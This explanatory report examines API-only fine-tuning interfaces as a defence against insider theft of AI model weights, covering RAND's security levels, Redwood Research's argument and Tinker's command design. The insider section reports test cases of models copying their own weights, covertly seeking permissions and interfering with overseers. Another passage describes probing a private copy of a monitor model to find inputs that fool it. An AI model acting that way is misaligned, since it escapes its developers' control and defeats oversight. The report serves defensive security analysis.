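# API-only fine-tuning access and insider threats to frontier model weights

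## Model weights, insiders and the proposal

API-only fine-tuning access is a security arrangement for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers train and query the company's models through a remote service, called an application programming interface (API), without access to the files that make up the models. It is meant to make theft and misuse harder for insiders, who are people, and now AI agents, with legitimate access to the company's systems. No published experiment measures how much theft the arrangement prevents. The case for it relies on attack research, the judgement of security experts, recorded cases of insider theft and, at some points, one person's estimate.

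### What the weights are

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Once training ends, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture (the plan of layers and connections) and enough computing hardware can run the model.

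Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a model's initial training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) put the computing cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids almost all of the expense. RAND added that a thief without the architecture might work it out from the structure of the weights.

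The size of the files follows from simple arithmetic. Developers often store each weight in two bytes, so for a model with a trillion weights:

10¹² weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

The sizes of published models fit this calculation once the number of bytes used to store each weight is taken into account. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a model with 27 billion weights that takes up about 56 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and about 31 at one. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, found that the download was 958.52 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per weight. Moonshot's model card for its successor, *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in four bits (half a byte) each. The original files total about 1.56 terabytes. All of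 these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Companies that keep their weights private seldom publish sizes, and RAND relied on an outside estimate when it placed GPT-4 in the terabytes.

RAND thought this large size helped defenders, since copying terabytes is easier to notice than copying a document. But two terabytes take only about 27 minutes to transfer over a ten-gigabit-per-second link, and about four and a half hours over a link a tenth as fast. Weights can also be compressed. *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026) offers a version of Kimi K3 compressed to about 0.93 terabytes in 94 parts, and the person who made it did not own enough hardware to run it. Compression this heavy usually reduces a model's quality somewhat, but a thief may well accept that.

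A company cannot revoke stolen weights as it would a stolen password, because the thief has a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about weights that a developer releases on purpose, noting that hosting sites can take down their copies but anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep, alter and share them. A thief can also train away the model's safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor how the stolen model is used nor send out a correction. Newer models will overtake it and lower its commercial value, but it will remain just as capable of harm.

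The same survey reported that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025, although RAND had already counted at least one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak reassurance, because a thief who wanted to keep using a stolen model would have reason to hide the theft.

### Fine-tuning, and why so many researchers can read the weights

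Developers build a model in stages. Pre-training on an enormous body of text and other material produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, on new data or new rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers supply examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

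Much of the research inside AI companies is fine-tuning, partly because pre-training takes so much computing power that a company can afford few full-size attempts. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power but a great deal of human labour, as developers alternate between training and testing until the model behaves as they wish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that, since early 2025, improvements in ability have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing when the model is used. In one small example from *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, scored 3.5 points higher than the original with the same number of weights. Safety researchers also fine-tune models, for instance to learn how a change in training affects a model's behaviour.

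Researchers usually run such an experiment with a Python script on a machine that can read the weights. The script loads the weights into memory and feeds the model a batch of examples. It calculates how far the outputs are from the target and which direction to adjust each weight to reduce the error, then makes the changes and repeats the process with the next batch. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights.

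Read access to a model's weights, meaning permission to load them on a machine where one can run one's own code, is in practice also the ability to copy them. Loading the weights is easy. The instructions on Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Instruct 0905 BF16*, a page for a version of the trillion-weight Kimi K2 that stores each weight in two bytes, consist of an import line and one function call. After that call, the weights are in the memory of a program that the researcher wrote, and the program can do whatever the researcher likes with them. A line of code that saves a checkpoint to the team's storage looks much like a line that saves a copy to steal.

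It is uncertain how many researchers work this way. The only figure at hand comes from *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, by Redwood Research, which studies how companies can use AI systems safely even when they cannot trust them. It gives an informed guess, not based on a survey, that among researchers at leading AI developers whose work involves fine-tuning, 90% do it with scripts on machines that have access to the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, and judged that people use the weights often but that most uses do not require flexible read access. If both judgements are about right, many researchers rarely use the full extent of their access to the weights.

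### Who counts as an insider

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, reduce the US government's definitions of insider risk to two elements: someone has authorised access, and they then do harm, intentionally or not. Their paper is about government agencies and classified information, but the definition suits AI companies equally well. An outside attacker has to get through a company's defences, whereas an insider starts with valid credentials and knowledge of the systems (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about several kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, although this judgement is not backed by a count of incidents.

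Four kinds of insider matter here, because the usual defences work unevenly against them.

A malicious employee acts on their own initiative, out of greed, grievance or conviction. They may have joined the company in good faith and changed later, so a background check at hiring can miss the danger. They know where the weights are and can wait for a convenient moment.

A recruited or coerced employee acts for somebody else. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job for the purpose among the ways to steal weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that states seek access to American AI technology by recruiting insiders and through deceptive remote hiring, and cites North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get IT jobs in the United States. An employee backed by a state may receive tools, instructions and a safe place to send the files, none of which a lone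 thief can count on.

The careless employee intends no harm. An outsider tricks this person into giving up a password, or finds an exposed credential, and then uses the employee's account. Screening for loyalty doesn't prevent this, since the employee is loyal. The intruder's requests look legitimate to the company's systems because they come from an account authorized to make them.

The fourth kind is an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools. An agent that runs experiments with a researcher's permissions can read whatever the researcher can read. Pistillo and colleagues collect cases from tests in which models tried to copy their own weights, covertly sought extra permissions or interfered with the people and software overseeing them. They caution that how a model behaves in a hostile test does not establish how it will behave in ordinary use. An agent can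 also leak material by mistake or because someone gave it misleading instructions. The threat of dismissal or prison, which deters some human thieves, would not obviously deter an agent.

Vetting, training and the threat of prosecution all depend on a person's character or motives, so each fails against at least one of these insiders. Restricting read access is attractive mainly because it limits what an account can reach regardless of the user's motives.

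### Three separate harms

Discussions of insider risk often run together three things that an insider might do.

One is to copy the weights and take them out of the company, with the permanent loss described above.

Another is to use or retrain the model without supervision, which an insider can do without taking the weights out of the company. A researcher with read access can run the most capable model on the company's own machines through a private script, keeping the questions and answers out of the usual logs. The same researcher can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that people within AI companies could use advanced internal models to develop bioweapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Redwood Research describes a less obvious danger to companies that use one model to monitor employees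 and other models. An insider with the monitoring model's weights could test inputs on a private copy until one fooled it, then use that input to get a forbidden action past the monitor the company runs.

The remaining harm is the leaking of design knowledge, such as the architecture, the training methods and the choice of data. An insider can leak this without copying terabytes of data. RAND observed that an architecture is compact enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many employees have to know it to do their jobs. A microphone may be enough. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the company had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights or source code. The value of a leaked architecture is in doubt.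 Redwood's author believes that architectural changes account for a minority of algorithmic progress since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design most current models build on.

### The proposal

Only the few researchers whose work requires reading a model's weights should keep permission to read them. The rest should train and query the model through a training interface on servers where they cannot run their own code.

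Neither half of the proposal is wholly new. In 2024 RAND urged AI companies to authorise fewer people to access the weights and to harden the interfaces through which others use them. It found neither measure in wide use and thought both feasible within a year. The obstacle was research, because the training services that companies sold applied the provider's own training method to a customer's data, which is of little use to someone whose job is to invent training methods. Redwood changed its assessment when Thinking Machines released Tinker, a service with commands basic enough for users to write many training methods of their own while the model stays on the provider's servers. Redwood discloses that Thinking Machines had given it early access. Tinker's release showed that the design works as a product, but its customers were training open models, whose weights are not secret. It did not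 show whether an AI company's own staff could do most of their research on its secret models in this way, and Redwood offers a forecast on that question.

The proposal protects against some of the three harms much more than others. It helps most against copying, because a researcher who never has the weights in his own program cannot simply save them to disk. He would have to break into the servers or try to reconstruct the model from its answers.

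API-only access protects only partially against unsupervised use. Every request passes through a service that the company controls and can log, but the researcher still has permission to train the model and might disguise harmful training as harmless work. Redwood considers it unclear whether anyone can reliably prevent or detect that.

The proposal does the least to protect design knowledge. A training interface can hide the architecture from people who only train and query the model, but it has no effect on what colleagues remember or tell one another.

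The restriction also has drawbacks. Some research requires direct access to the weights, and a remote service may be slower or waste computing power. Evaluating the proposal therefore requires weighing how much insider risk it removes against what a company gives up.

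## How a training interface works without handing over the weights

Tinker is a training interface whose public documentation details which computations happen on which machine. Thinking Machines, an AI startup, announced it in October 2025 as a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. It became generally available on 12 December, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The user writes an ordinary Python script and runs it on a computer that needs no graphics processor. According to *Tinker*, Thinking Machines' overview of the service, the script contains the training data, the rules for scoring answers and the loop that controls each next step. To use the model, the script sends commands over the network to servers that hold the weights and do the heavy computing. To train a different model, the user changes one name in the script. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists models from 4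 billion weights up to the 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so users can train models too large to store on their laptops.

### The commands in order

The first command, `create_lora_training_client`, tells the server to attach a LoRA adapter to the chosen model. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a neural network keeps its weights in grids of numbers, or matrices, and full fine-tuning may change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

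W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 8192 rows and 8192 columns, and the adapter has rank 32, which Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient* gives as Tinker's default. Then B has 8192 rows and 32 columns, A has 32 rows and 8192 columns, and their product has the same shape as W. But the adapter has far fewer values to learn:

W: 8192 × 8192 = 67,108,864 values

B and A together: 2 × 8192 × 32 = 524,288 values, or 1/128 as many

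An adapter of rank r has 2r/d times as many parameters as the square matrix of width d that it modifies, so doubling the rank doubles the size of the adapter. The low rank that keeps the adapter small also restricts it, because at rank 32 the update BA can shift the layer's output in only 32 independent directions. Researchers have studied separately whether this is enough to match full training.

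The servers can process an input x by computing Wx and B(Ax) and adding the results, so they never need to write the correction into W. Many users can therefore share one copy of the original model. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* describes pools of machines that process several users' adapters in lock-step.

The next command, `forward_backward`, does most of the computation in training. The script sends a batch of tokens and the name of a loss, a formula for how far the model is from what the user wants. In the forward half, the server runs the model with its adapter and computes a logprob for each target token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that token. In the backward half, the server works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each value in B and A would raise or lower the loss. It then adds the gradient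 to a running total kept on the server.

Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* lists the outputs returned to the user as the logprobs and the total loss. A separate reference page, *TrainingClient*, says the result also includes gradients, although the itemised outputs contain none. A company that adopted the design for a secret model would want to be certain whether users receive gradients, because gradients depend on the weights.

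`optim_step` then uses the accumulated gradients to update the adapter. The user sends settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change, and the server computes the update. Users can choose between two optimizers (rules for turning gradients into changes) but can't supply their own. The options are the standard AdamW and Dimuon, a newer one that Thinking Machines' *What's new* recommends for runs with a large supervised stage.

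`sample` generates text from the model in its current state. The script sends the prompt as tokens, the number of answers to generate, and a setting for how random they should be. The server returns the answers as tokens. According to Thinking Machines' *SamplingClient*, it can also return log probabilities (logprobs) for the generated tokens, for the most likely alternatives at each position, or for prompt tokens that the user specifies. Researchers need these numbers for many training methods, but an attacker may also use them to infer something about the weights.

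Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes separate Tinker commands for saving work to resume later, saving a version to query, and exporting a version to download. The first two give the user a path, which is a text address for a file on Thinking Machines' servers. The user can tell the service to load the file without being able to read it. For an export, the service issues temporary download links.

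The saved files are small. An example listing in Thinking Machines' *tinker checkpoint* shows a 102-megabyte checkpoint for querying and a 306-megabyte one for resuming training. The second is three times as large, as expected, since AdamW keeps two running averages alongside each value in the adapter.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model to solve arithmetic problems. A script on the researcher's machine converts a problem into tokens, sends them to the server and requests four answers. The server returns the answers as tokens, with a log probability for each token.

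The script turns the tokens back into text and checks the answers. If two are right and two are wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 gives what researchers call advantages: +0.5 for each right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. The script sends the answer tokens back to the server with their original logprobs and advantages, and names a built-in loss:

loss = −Σ exp(new logprob − original logprob) × advantage

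The sum runs over every token in the answers. The exponential is the probability the model now gives a token, divided by the probability it had when the server sampled it. The two probabilities can differ because the adapter has changed since then, or because the sampling and training machines round numbers differently.

If a token in a right answer had a logprob of −1.5 at sampling and has one of −1.4 now, the ratio is e^0.1, about 1.105. Multiplied by the advantage of 0.5, it contributes about −0.55 to the loss. Training lowers the loss by making this token more likely. For a token in a wrong answer, the sign flips and training makes the token less likely. Another built-in loss, PPO (proximal policy optimization), discourages large changes by limiting how much the loss can fall when the ratio moves outside a set range, by default 0.8 to 1.2 in Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 202*.

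After `forward_backward`, the script calls `optim_step`, requests a sampler that uses the updated adapter, and starts on the next problem. The documentation for retrain, a training program that can run on Tinker, describes the same division of labour, with the dataset and scoring kept on the user's machine and each new checkpoint kept on the server.

The following traffic crosses the network:

| Command | From user to server | From server to user |
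|---|---|---|
| Create an adapter | Model name, rank, other settings | A handle for the training session |
| Sample | Prompt tokens, sampling settings | Answer tokens, logprobs |
| `forward_backward` with the built-in loss above | Answer tokens, original logprobs, advantages, name of the loss | New logprobs, total loss |
| `optim_step` | Learning rate and other settings | A response when the update is done |
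| Save on the server | A name for the checkpoint | A path |
| Download | The path of an exported checkpoint | Adapter files |

The reward program and the correct answers stay on the researcher's machine, and the original weights stay on the server. For a training step on a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each, the script would upload about 12 megabytes, at three numbers per token and four bytes per number. The trillion-weight model in the earlier calculation takes up 2 terabytes, more than 160,000 times as much.

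### Losses that the user writes

Researchers who invent training methods often need a loss function that the provider has not thought of. Letting them upload Python code to the server would be the simplest solution, but the code could read the weights, which the interface is meant to prevent.

Tinker's `forward_backward_custom` gets around this by evaluating the loss on the user's machine. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains the procedure:

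1. The server runs the model forward and sends the logprobs to the user.
2. The user's machine calculates the loss from the logprobs, with whatever function the researcher has written.
3. The user's machine works out how much the loss would change with each logprob, which gives one number per token.
4. The server receives these numbers, runs the model forward again and carries the gradient back to the adapter.

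The result is exact because of the chain rule from calculus. Write ℓᵢ for the logprob of token i, and gᵢ for the derivative of the loss L with respect to ℓᵢ. The gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter's values is then:

∇L = Σ gᵢ ∇ℓᵢ

The user's machine can compute every gᵢ without the weights, and the server can compute every ∇ℓᵢ without the user's loss function. For example, suppose the loss is ℓ², where ℓ is a single logprob whose current value is −2. The derivative is 2ℓ, so the user's machine sends back −4. The server then trains on the loss −4ℓ, which has the same gradient at that point as the original.

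Because of the second forward pass, this method takes 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary `forward_backward` and up to three times as long, according to Thinking Machines. Fireworks AI offers the same command on its own service and also runs the user's function on the user's machine. Redwood Research, in its early account of Tinker, wrongly stated that the function ran on the server.

Thinking Machines has since added an experimental command, `create_custom_loss`, that sends the function to the server if the server supports it. This saves the extra pass but brings user-written code much closer to the weights.

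### Why a few small commands are enough

In older services that train on a customer's dataset, such as the OpenAI ones Redwood Research gives as examples, the provider's code controls the whole training loop. Tinker gives the user control of the loop, so the user's script can inspect the results after each batch and decide what to send next. The equation for ∇L covers a wide range of methods, because for each of them the researcher only has to choose some tokens and a number gᵢ for each token.

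In supervised fine-tuning, every token in an example answer gets a gᵢ of −1 and every token in the prompt gets 0, so training makes the example answers more likely and does not train the model to predict the prompt.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, of which a person or program has marked one as better. One version of the loss, in the style of a method called direct preference optimization, is:

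loss = −log σ(β(P − R))

Here P is the total logprob of the preferred answer, R is the total for the rejected one, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each token of the preferred answer gets a gᵢ of −β(1 − σ(β(P − R))), and each token of the rejected answer gets the same number with a plus sign instead of a minus. If β is 0.1 and the two answers are equally likely under the model, these values are −0.05 and +0.05. As the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, both values shrink towards zero and the training signal weakens. The full method measures P and R relative to the original model's logprobs, which the user can get through the sampling commands.

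In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers. For the first loss in the arithmetic example, gᵢ is minus the ratio times the advantage. The server can run the same computation in all these cases, whatever the researcher's reason for choosing those numbers.

Under this approach, the user's loss can depend only on logprobs and the user's own data, so it cannot use activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model. The user also cannot change the model's architecture. These limits seriously constrain some research but hardly affect the rest.

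The design is also available outside Thinking Machines. Baseten offers many of the same commands, and TuFT, an open-source server, accepts commands from Tinker's own client software. An AI company protecting a secret model would presumably run such a service on its own machines and would not have to design the interface from scratch. It would still have to secure the servers, and software that works for open models has not been shown to withstand a determined insider.

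### What counts as API-only access

A person or AI agent has API-only access to a model if they can train and query it through a training interface, but no code they control runs where it can read the model's weights. "The weights" here include the original weights and those of any complete model trained from them, but not an adapter on its own.

The definition applies to everything an account can reach. A researcher who uses the training interface every day has read access if they can also log in to the storage that holds the checkpoints. So does an engineer who maintains the interface's servers and can run programs on them.

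A remote shell, which lets someone type commands on a distant machine, fails the test if that machine can read the weights, even if the user never downloads anything and the company records every command. Blocking the machine's outgoing connections would be useful because it would make it harder to copy the weights off the machine, but the shell would still fail the test.

Exporting a merged checkpoint also fails. Merging adds the adapter's correction to the original weights to produce a single ordinary model. Thinking Machines gives the formula, with a scaling constant that the simpler version above leaves out:

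W_merged = W + BA × (alpha / rank)

Someone who downloads the merged model has a complete, working model. If they also have the adapter, they can subtract the correction and recover W, apart from rounding error. Tinker's merging tool runs on the user's machine and takes a public or local copy of the original model, according to Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.weights.build_hf_model*. If the original model were secret, the user would have no such copy, and the company would have to ensure that its servers never offered a merged model for download.

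Downloading the adapter alone does not hand over W, because B and A contain only a correction to W and cannot run as a model without it. The adapter might still leak information about W, since its dimensions reveal the widths of the layers it fits and the gradients that shaped it depended on W. How much an attacker could learn this way is a separate question. A cautious company could avoid the risk by keeping adapters on the server, where researchers can use them just as well for most purposes.

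A training interface can offer full-weight training without handing over the weights if the resulting checkpoint stays on the server. Tinker offers only LoRA, but Redwood Research thinks an interface of this kind could easily support full-weight training, though without batching different users' runs together. Together AI's *API Reference* already describes a training server with both LoRA and full-weight sessions, which use much the same commands. But a full-weight checkpoint is a complete model, so letting a user download it would amount to handing over the weights. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* mentions full-weight exports, and a company with secret models would have to control where these go and who can read them.

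The hardest case is the loss function that a user uploads, which Thinking Machines restricts heavily. The function receives logprobs and the user's own inputs, and returns a loss and some summary numbers. It may use only mathematical operations from two standard libraries, and it cannot branch on the values it receives or bring in outside data. Tinker's client software traces the function and checks it against these rules before uploading it. The server therefore receives something closer to a formula than a program, which the provider's software evaluates.

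On that basis, the uploaded loss can be allowed, but only if the server enforces the rules itself. A malicious insider can alter the client software on their own machine, so a check there offers no protection against them. A flaw in the software that evaluates the formulas might also let a carefully built upload run as ordinary code, giving the insider the equivalent of a remote shell. A company unwilling to take that risk can keep custom losses on the user's machine and accept slower training.

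## Why fewer people with read access should mean less theft

A company that gives 500 people read access to a model's weights depends on the honesty and care of all 500. Any one of them could copy the files, and so could an intruder who took over one of their accounts. If the company moves 450 of them to API-only access, far fewer people can do this, and theft should become less likely. That conclusion depends on five premises:

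1. Many researchers have read access now. If only a handful did, there would be little access to take away.
2. Most of their work can go through a training interface. Otherwise the company would have to grant so many exceptions that little would change.
3. The interface does not itself leak the weights, either through a flaw in its servers or through the numbers it returns.
4. The company can see and stop misuse through the interface.
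5. The routes that stay open do not carry most of the risk. They include the researchers who keep read access, the engineers who run the servers, and outsiders who break in without using a researcher's account.

The argument about theft could hold even if premise 4 is false. A company that could not detect harmful training runs would still have made its weights harder to copy, though it would have gained much less protection against unsupervised use. Premise 5 covers only the weights. A company cannot gather its design knowledge on secured servers the way it can its weights, as a later RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights points out.

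Most of the argument comes from RAND and Redwood Research. This section gives their versions of it, then the evidence on premise 1. The following sections test premises 2 to 5.

### RAND's rules for working with weights

RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND asked experts to rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed with each method. The study then proposed five lists of protective measures, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one class of attacker and all the weaker ones.

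RAND first lists insiders as a threat to defend against at SL3, in the same class as criminal syndicates. At SL2, the whole development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to other servers if those copies get the same protection. RAND warned that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a company that stops at SL2.

The levels rest on expert judgement, and each score is a rough centre of the experts' opinions. Only two of the 32 people RAND interviewed specialised in insider threats, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The study does not measure how much theft the SL3 measures would prevent.

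Sella Nevo, who led the study, said in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that it recommends 167 measures across the five levels. Asked for the most important one, he warned that no handful of measures is enough, then began with access. He said a company should first bring every copy of the weights into one controlled system, then reduce the number of people who can read them and harden its interfaces.

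RAND's SL3 list would bar everyone from reading a copy of the weights directly, because direct read access makes copying trivial. People who work with the weights would have to use one of three arrangements.

Under the first, researchers can call only functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse. RAND sketched two such functions for fine-tuning. A forward function accepts embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and returns the final layer's output. A backward function accepts gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs. Researchers can calculate the loss between the two calls without access to the weights.

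RAND's sketch resembles Tinker's method for custom losses and was published more than a year before Tinker appeared. Tinker's method returns one logprob per target token, whereas RAND's forward function would return the full results of the last layer. That would give researchers more freedom, but it would also give attackers more numbers to study. RAND also left out any command for updating the weights, so its sketch would have needed more work to become a working service.

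RAND would offer these functions only to trusted researchers, and it cautioned that a function can be unsafe even if it never copies the weights outright. For example, if a function returns the weight at a given position, a user can collect all the weights by calling it for every position. RAND gave a similar warning about functions that run the model with any loss the user chooses and return the result. If the user's code can reach the weights, a "loss" could ignore the model's answers and return a weight instead. Thinking Machines' limits on uploaded loss functions guard against this kind of abuse.

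The second arrangement lets people run any code on a secured server that sends out very little data. The third lets them work freely in a guarded room, on computers with no outside connections, as long as no storage device enters or leaves. Neither counts as API-only access, since the protection comes from controlling what leaves the server or the room. RAND's rules therefore accommodate researchers whose work does not fit a fixed set of commands.

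RAND also capped the number of people with each of the riskier permissions:

| Permission | Most people allowed at SL3 |
|---|---|
| Run any code on the weights, with limited output | 100 |
| Work with the weights in an isolated network | 50 |
| Make copies of the weights | 20 |

These permissions would expire unless renewed. Security staff would review sensitive actions before they took effect, and employees with access to the weights would go through extensive screening every six months. RAND doesn't explain how it chose the caps, and elsewhere in the SL3 rules it suggests a limit of 50 accounts for the kind of access that it caps at 100 people, so the numbers are best treated as rough guides.

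The experts disagreed especially about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company drastically reduces the number of people authorised to access them, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Even RAND's caps would allow 170 people, well above the low tens, if the three groups did not overlap.

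RAND answered that constrained interfaces make the trade-off much less severe. Without an interface, researchers who lose read access can no longer work on the model, so a strict limit prevents a great deal of research. An interface lets a company have hundreds of people training a model while only a few dozen can read its weights. How much research the company would still lose depends on premise 2.

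### Redwood's argument

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a similar recommendation in October 2025. His argument starts from how freely researchers' scripts can operate once they load the weights. The size of the files offers less protection than one might expect, because machine-learning research often produces very large files anyway. A thief could also split the weights into fragments and take them out one at a time. Shlegeris judged that most researchers at AI companies could misuse the weights fairly easily, and that stealing them was "plausibly doable" for someone determined and fairly creative.

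With a training interface, a malicious researcher would instead have to hack the servers to steal the weights. Shlegeris considers defending those servers "wildly easier" than stopping people from misusing their access to the weights. He doesn't explain why in detail, but the two jobs clearly differ. On a research machine, legitimate and malicious programs both load the weights, calculate with them and write large files, and researchers constantly write new programs. A security team therefore has to work out what each program is for. A training interface accepts a short list of commands and can reject everything else, so the team can examine the code behind those commands before anyone uses it and whenever it changes.

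RAND's advice for SL3 follows the same reasoning and focuses mainly on reducing the attack surface, meaning the parts of a system that an attacker can reach and try to exploit. RAND also advises companies to keep the code that touches the weights simple and to use as little outside software in it as possible. An interface would provide less of this benefit if its server ran a lot of complicated training software.

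One flaw in the server could expose the weights to every user of the interface. That is no worse than giving all of them read access from the start. The outcome could be worse if the company trusted the interface enough to open it to thousands of people who had never had access to the model.

Shlegeris thinks restricting read access would be "a big win" even if 10% of researchers still needed to read the weights, because the security team could concentrate on those researchers. He also points out that researchers were happy to switch from running models themselves to querying them on central servers, which suggests that they will accept an interface if it is convenient.

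Shlegeris's opinion is informed, but he has some connection to the product. Redwood Research got early access to Tinker in return for reporting bugs and letting Thinking Machines use its name in the launch announcement. He disclosed this and said he had no strong view on whether the product was good for the world overall. His claim about defending servers is a judgement, and he reports no test in which attackers tried both kinds of system.

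### How many people can read the weights now

The clearest public statement on numbers comes from Nevo, who told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. He had interviewed senior staff at leading AI companies for the RAND study, so he was in a good position to know. But he gave only a rough figure and named no companies, so his statement cannot be applied to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind specifically.

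Redwood Research's 90% guess covers only researchers who fine-tune models, and it doesn't include a number of people. Shlegeris acknowledged that many company employees knew about designs as good as Tinker's before he did. Some companies may therefore have already been using or building similar interfaces, in which case his guess could be too high for them.

Other evidence suggests that access was loosely controlled until recently. In 2024 RAND noted that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, gave researchers full access to the weights. Nevo thought companies were working towards keeping all their copies in one controlled system but had not fully done so. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and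 laptops, though he expects this to become less common. RAND's rules forbid keeping weights on laptops from SL2 upwards, although SL2 is not meant to stop insiders.

Anthropic has since published more about its controls in the weight-security appendix of its *Risk Report* (February 2026). The appendix describes limits on outgoing data and a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing the weights. Technical controls prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the protected area, and privileged cloud users must log in again every hour. An employee with read access under these controls has much less freedom than a researcher with an unmonitored machine.

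The appendix says Anthropic's security programme is not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The term therefore refers to a person's permissions, not their skill. Anthropic says defending against these insiders would take more investment in security than it has made so far. Anthropic redacted part of the appendix for public safety, and the published text does not give the number of people with access or mention whether researchers fine-tune through an internal interface.

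An earlier version of Anthropic's policy drew the same line. It promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who had no access to systems that process model weights, according to the passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. Removing a researcher's read access could therefore move them from the "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic does not claim to stop, to the basic insiders, whom it does. But this depends on how Anthropic reads its own definition. Someone with API-only access still uses a training server that processes the weights, so they might still count as a sophisticated insider.

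According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic followed the February report with one in August, in which it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This matters for read access because a count of employees leaves out any AI agents that can read the weights.

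Anthropic is also testing how much productivity its staff would lose under much stricter security. In the October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company reports that it built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and ran workloads in it, but it gives no figure for the loss. It plans to run models for inference (answering queries, as opposed to training) in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. The roadmap also sets a target of January 2027 for central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. These disclosures don't include the number of people who can read the weights today.

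In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and that other organisations used its most capable models through an API. OpenAI also mentioned investing in safeguards against insiders, but the quoted passage does not give the number of employees with access.

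Premise 1 was therefore probably true in 2024 and 2025. Nevo and Shlegeris both had good sources, and their estimates agree with what RAND found about researchers' tools. The evidence for late 2026 is weaker. At least one company, Anthropic, has added controls that make read access harder to abuse, but nothing it has published shows whether fewer people now have that access.

### A worked example

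A simple calculation shows why the number of readers matters. If each of n people has the same chance p of stealing the weights in a year, and their decisions are independent, then:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nevo made a calculation of this kind for 80,000 Hours. He argued that no chief executive has 50 employees whom they can trust with at least 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Even with 50 employees trusted at 98%, the chance that none of them would steal the weights is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36% (Nevo said about 37%), which leaves a 64% chance that at least one would. He called the estimate simplistic and did not say what period the 2% risk covered.

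The next example uses invented numbers. A company has 500 readers, and each has a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The company then keeps 50 readers and moves the other 450 people to a training interface. Suppose an interface user is a twentieth as likely to steal the weights, which makes the yearly chance 0.005%:

1 − (0.999⁵⁰ × 0.99995⁴⁵⁰) ≈ 7%

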